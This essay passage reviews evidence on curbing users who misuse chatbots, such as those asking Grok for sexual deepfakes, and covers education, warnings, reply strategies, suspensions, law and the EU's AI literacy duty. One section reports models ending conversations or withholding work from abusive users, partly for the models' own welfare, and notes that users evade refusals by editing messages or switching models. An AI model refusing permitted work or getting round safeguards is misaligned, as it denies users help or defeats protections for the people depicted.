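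Different things might stop these users, but the harm they do may be the same. Joan would have been just as upset if Colin had posted the label as a joke.

Education helps most when the man doesn't know he is causing harm. The joker mostly knows this already, so a warning that makes him think briefly about the woman is more promising. Colin wants the label because he knows it will hurt Joan. A lesson on the effects of humiliation would only confirm that his plan will work, so he needs a sanction or a safeguard he can't get past.

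Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports on a survey of more than 7,000 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. In it, 3.2% said they had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes, and 18% had deliberately looked at them, most often out of curiosity. People who have done something cruel have a motive for calling it a joke, so the survey may overstate how many perpetrators were joking. Even a user who started as a joke can no longer say he wasn't thinking about the woman in the picture if he carries on after she has objected.

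### Teaching

In January 2026, during the controversy over Grok's images, researchers in Ireland launched Deepfakes/Real Harms, a free ten-minute online lesson that aims to correct myths about deepfake pornography. University College Cork's *World first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI generated explicit images* (2026) links belief in these myths with a higher risk of watching, sharing or making such pornography. The researchers tested the lesson on thousands of adults and a large group of university students. According to University College Cork, participants believed the myths less afterwards and reported weaker intentions to engage in deepfake abuse.

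That is encouraging for users who don't know about the harm. But people who have just spent ten minutes learning why something is wrong have an obvious reason to say they won't do it, and even if they mean it, they may act differently later when they have a photograph to use.

The evidence on teaching about AI in schools has a similar gap. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* describes workshops for pupils in Years 7 to 10. The 2026 evaluation compared 205 survey responses from before the workshops with 163 from afterwards. Pupils reported knowing more about AI and feeling more confident about it, and they got better at recognising it in services such as Netflix and TikTok. These results do not measure misuse, and pupils who understand AI better might just become better at misusing it.

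*Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement* (2026), another analysis of an Australian workshop, found that 23.2% of boys and 10.0% of girls said they had shared a deepfake, while 14.1% of boys and 24.0% of girls said they had reported one. The survey did not separate harmless deepfakes, such as a politician singing, from harmful ones. The figures support the researchers' suggestion of extra lessons for boys, but they don't show that a workshop reduces sharing.

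A trial on the discussion site Reddit did measure what people did afterwards. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour after moderators had removed one of their comments and software had scored it as toxic. The researchers randomly assigned the 893 who agreed either to a control group, which had no conversation, or to chatbots that used various approaches, such as telling stories or explaining the community's rules.

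When the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, people were hostile in 29% of conversations and reflective in 12%. When the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them ask about online behaviour in general, hostility fell to 11% and reflection rose to 34%. Some participants expressed remorse or asked for advice.

However, Foote and colleagues found no significant difference from the control group over the following four weeks, either in how toxic participants' comments were or in how often moderators removed them. The trial could have missed a small improvement, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models. The researchers offer another explanation that matters more for education: many participants already knew they had behaved badly, so telling them again would not have helped.

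The Reddit users had insulted people in arguments, and often said that the other person had started it. Someone who asks Grok to undress a stranger hasn't been provoked, so he might be easier to shame or might care less. We can't tell which from the trial, but the trial is a good reason not to treat repentance in a conversation, or a survey answer, as evidence of changed behaviour.

### Warnings before people act

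Twitter tested a warning on a far larger scale. For six weeks in early 2021, when a user was about to send a reply that software had classed as offensive, the site displayed the text and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomly assigned 219,052 users to receive these prompts or not.

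Users who received the prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users who did not. They sent about as many replies in total, so the prompts did not simply discourage them from talking. They were also 12.9% less likely to draft five or more offensive replies during the trial, which suggests the effect lasted beyond the prompt itself.

Most individual prompts failed. Users sent 69% of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, only 37 had become less offensive. Another 60 were just as offensive, often because the user had only replaced a letter or two with asterisks, and three were worse. People who saw the prompt repeatedly also became more likely to send their reply unchanged. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, but they reported these failures, and the random assignment makes the overall result hard to dismiss.

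Using a chatbot is most like posting on Twitter when a user tags Grok in a public thread, because other people will read his request. A user making a private request has no audience to be embarrassed in front of. A larger difference is that Twitter could not rewrite a user's insult, whereas a chatbot has to produce the abuse and can refuse. If the developer is sure that a request is abusive, asking the user to reconsider is a poor substitute for declining it.

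Warnings make more sense when the developer is unsure, as it must often be about messages flagged by a filter. A prompt asking whether the person in the photograph has agreed would delay an innocent user by a few seconds and might stop someone who is joking, but it would not stop someone prepared to lie.

A warning on the pornography site Pornhub is a closer comparison to a private chat, because people type their searches with nobody watching. From February 2021, users in Britain who searched for terms associated with sexual images of children saw a message about the law and a helpline. In March 2022 the project added reThink, a simple chatbot with prewritten replies that offered the same help.

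Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that such searches became less common during the project. Almost 82% of the roughly 2.2 million sessions that triggered a warning in the year to April 2023 did so only once. The researchers think this may mean many people stopped after one warning. But people who would have searched only once anyway look the same in these records, as do people who clear their browser history and start a new session.

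Switching the chatbot off provides a better test of its effect. Searches that triggered the warning made up 0.101% of the total in July 2021, before the chatbot was introduced, and 0.080% in July 2022, when it was running. The share rose to 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was disabled. This pattern is consistent with the chatbot having helped, but the evidence is weak because the months are a year apart, the wording of the warning changed in 2023, and some of the search terms were ambiguous. The researchers also had no figures from before the first warning, so they could not measure the warning's own effect.

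The chatbot was much worse at getting people to seek help. It appeared between 2.2 and 2.8 million times, depending on the count, and 1,656 people asked it for more information. The researchers could trace 68 helpline calls or chats to it. In a few thousand sessions, users continued the same searches despite repeated warnings. Those users presumably resemble people who persistently abuse chatbots, and another warning is unlikely to stop them.

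### How a chatbot answers an insult

When a user insults the chatbot, its reply is also a kind of warning. Voice assistants used to respond to sexual harassment meekly or evasively, and researchers have since tested whether other responses work better.

Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020), in *Empathy Is All You Need*, assigned each of 98 participants one form of abuse (insults, threats or swearing) to use on three voice assistants. One assistant avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. People felt less angry and more guilty after abusing the empathetic assistant. Guilt tends to restrain aggression, so this might make them less abusive later, but the experiment did not measure later behaviour. Participants were also following instructions, which gave them less reason to feel guilty.

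Onlookers, by contrast, prefer polite refusals, which scored consistently highly when Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked people to judge replies to abuse in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*. This finding can help a company choose how its chatbot should sound, but an appropriate reply may still have no effect on the person who receives it.

In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) studied how real abusers behave, using a chatbot that the public could talk to through Amazon's Alexa. Over three months in 2020, the chatbot answered offensive remarks in more than 11,000 conversations with one of several scripted strategies. The table shows how often users made another offensive remark in the same conversation.

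| The chatbot's reply | Users who offended again |
|---|---|
| Asks why the user said it | 95.2% |
| Declines to discuss it | 91.8% |
| Says the remark is inappropriate and changes the subject | 47.1% |
| Declines to discuss it and changes the subject | 46.6% |
| Sympathises and changes the subject | 43.2% |
| Declines, uses the user's name and changes the subject | 40.6% |

Changing the subject roughly halved the rate of repeated abuse, and the rest of the chatbot's reply made little difference. Asking users why they had said something was meant to make them reflect, but they mostly repeated the abuse. The advantage of addressing users by name is uncertain, because the chatbot could do this only with people who had given their names.

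This may be partly because a question about the user's favourite musician gives him something else to answer. The change of subject succeeds within the conversation, but that doesn't show how he behaves the next day. Li and colleagues also worry that a chatbot with a female voice that moves past sexual remarks without comment may teach users that abuse goes unnoticed. In their results, a chatbot that called the remark inappropriate before changing the subject did about as well as one that didn't, which suggests that developers can have the chatbot object with little loss of effectiveness.

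These experiments concern users who insult a chatbot. Their findings apply only loosely to users who want a chatbot's help in abusing someone else. For those users, changing the subject amounts to a refusal, and they may easily switch to another chatbot.

### Ending the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps. The main aim was to protect the models rather than to sanction users. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status and wanted an easy precaution in case they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. The models are supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the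 user have failed, or when the user asks them to. Anthropic also told them not to do so if someone might be about to harm themselves or others.

Ending a conversation would be a very mild punishment, because the user can start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message to continue the old one differently. Ending a long exchange might still help against persistent users, since people who goad a chatbot tend to have more success as the conversation goes on. But a user who can go back three messages and try again loses little progress.

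Models also differ in how they respond to abuse during harmless tasks. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent eight models ordinary requests for help with tasks such as coding and writing, then made the user's messages steadily more abusive over five turns. By the last turn, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had told the user in 24 of 48 conversations that it would not continue, without offering any way to resume. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15. Four models never did, including Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5.

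The models that stayed in the conversation differed in how much they helped. Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 final replies but did some work in only seven, and in 47 it objected to how the user was treating it. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44. Gemini never mentioned the user's tone, even when it left the conversation.

Withholding help until the insults stop is a small sanction, and stating that condition at least tells the user how to lift it. Gemini's curt exits penalize the user without explaining what to change. It is unknown whether either approach makes people more polite, because Guey and colleagues wrote the abusive messages themselves and studied only the replies. They also used the models through a programming interface, where announcing that a conversation is over doesn't end it.

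### Suspensions and arrests

A company has to tell users what it forbids before it sanctions them. Most companies do this in a usage policy, which is the weakest form of education because few people read it. A judge has found that Grok's screens did not draw enough attention to xAI's terms. Making rules more visible can help. Katsaros and colleagues cite a study of Reddit's science forum in which displaying the rules made newcomers more likely to follow them.

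Some chatbots mention the rules when they refuse, as Grok's rivals usually did in Reuters' tests. If users continue, companies can suspend their accounts and report suspected crimes. xAI says it suspended more than 50,000 accounts in 2026. It has also sued a user.

The number of suspensions does not measure how much abuse they prevented. A rise could mean that xAI had become stricter or that more people were misusing Grok. Better evidence would be how many suspended users came back under another name, as Terry Harwood allegedly did, and whether users warned before suspension behaved better than those who were not.

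Suspension probably matters most to users who value the account, such as people who rely on a chatbot for work. Someone who opened a free account to make one picture loses nothing if it is suspended. Bans can also backfire. Foote and colleagues point to evidence that punishing people on one site may drive them to more extreme communities. The chatbot equivalent would be moving to an open model with its refusals removed.

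Explaining a sanction may make it work better. In research on Reddit that Katsaros and colleagues describe, users whose posts moderators had removed were less likely to have later posts removed if they received a reason. An explanation of a sentence or two can teach users the rules at a time when they have some interest in learning them.

Criminal law has had less visible success so far. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined three websites after the United States passed the Take It Down Act and MrDeepFakes, a major deepfake pornography site, closed. It found no lasting fall in sharing on any of the three, compared with the researchers' estimate of what people would have shared had neither event happened. This suggests that passing a law, by itself, deters few of the people who use such sites. It doesn't show that the law is useless, because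 these users are among the most committed, some may have moved there from MrDeepFakes, and the Act's removal duty was not yet enforceable.

One reason may be that offenders don't expect to get caught. After interviews with perpetrators and victims, *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* concluded that people can make these pictures largely without any real or perceived threat of consequences. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. If so, a refusal followed by a prompt suspension might deter more people than a two-year sentence that few offenders serve.

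### The EU's duty to promote AI literacy

European companies have a legal duty to teach some people about AI, but it hardly covers the users who cause abusive output. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also prohibits certain intimate images, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy. Companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

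The European Union explains in recital 8 that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The change is easy to defend for a business with four employees, but it also makes the duty harder to enforce, since a company that circulates a short guide has arguably taken a measure.

The duty covers staff and other people who operate or use an AI system on the company's behalf. If the garden centre is in Ireland, it should teach the manager who sets up the plant chatbot, and perhaps an outside consultant who runs it. In deciding what to teach, it has to consider the people it will use the system on. A sensible lesson might cover what to do when a customer uses the chatbot against a cashier.

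Nobody has to teach Colin AI literacy, because he is a customer and does nothing on the garden centre's behalf. The same goes for the millions of people who use Grok or ChatGPT at home. The recital describes AI literacy as a matter for education and lifelong learning, and mentions a framework for primary and secondary schools. But the Commission and member states have to support companies' efforts under Article 4, not run courses for the public. Joan would benefit only indirectly, unless her job includes working with the chatbot.

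### Does education shift the burden?

Emphasising education can seem to excuse developers. A company releases a product that makes fake nude images of people, and schools, universities and the public then have to learn how to behave around it. Deepfakes/Real Harms is a small example. A university developed it and offers it free, while the companies whose tools make such images collect subscription fees. People may also resent being taught these lessons. One of the Reddit users told the chatbot, "I'm not receptive to you pushing accountability for the site environment on me."

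It is hard to feel much sympathy for that user, who had posted a toxic comment. John Twomey, who led the Cork research, criticised people in the Irish Examiner's *UCC researchers launch world-first tool to curb harmful AI deepfake abuse* for blaming Grok as if it were a person, and said that "human users are the ones deciding to harass and defame people". Teaching users not to do this is as fair as teaching people not to drink and drive, which is not seen as favouring car makers.

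The complaint is much stronger when the lesson is for the targets. Advising women not to post holiday photographs asks them to give up something because other people might misuse it, and does nothing to stop either the user or the developer. A school with one hour for the subject should probably spend most of it teaching students not to make the pictures, and the rest teaching them how to report them.

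Teaching users also need not reduce the developer's responsibility, since blaming one party doesn't automatically lessen the other's blame. The Cork researchers themselves say that education must complement regulation. The EU's prohibition on intimate images, for example, requires safeguards against foreseeable misuse, so a developer can't defend itself by saying that users should have known better. If the developer runs the system through its own website, its safeguards could include tracking and reporting misuse, which would also make it partly responsible for sanctioning users.

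Money and attention are limited, even if blame isn't. A minister who has announced a literacy campaign may feel less pressure to regulate, and a company may prefer to pay for posters than for a better filter. That would be a poor choice, given the likely size of the effects. The invented photo-editing company's chatbot made 200 abusive pictures a month. If a warning worked as well as Twitter's did, about 187 would remain, whereas the ordinary check in that example left 40. The company could reasonably add the warning to the check, but using the warning instead would leave about 147 more abusive pictures a month, which would be hard to justify to the people in them.
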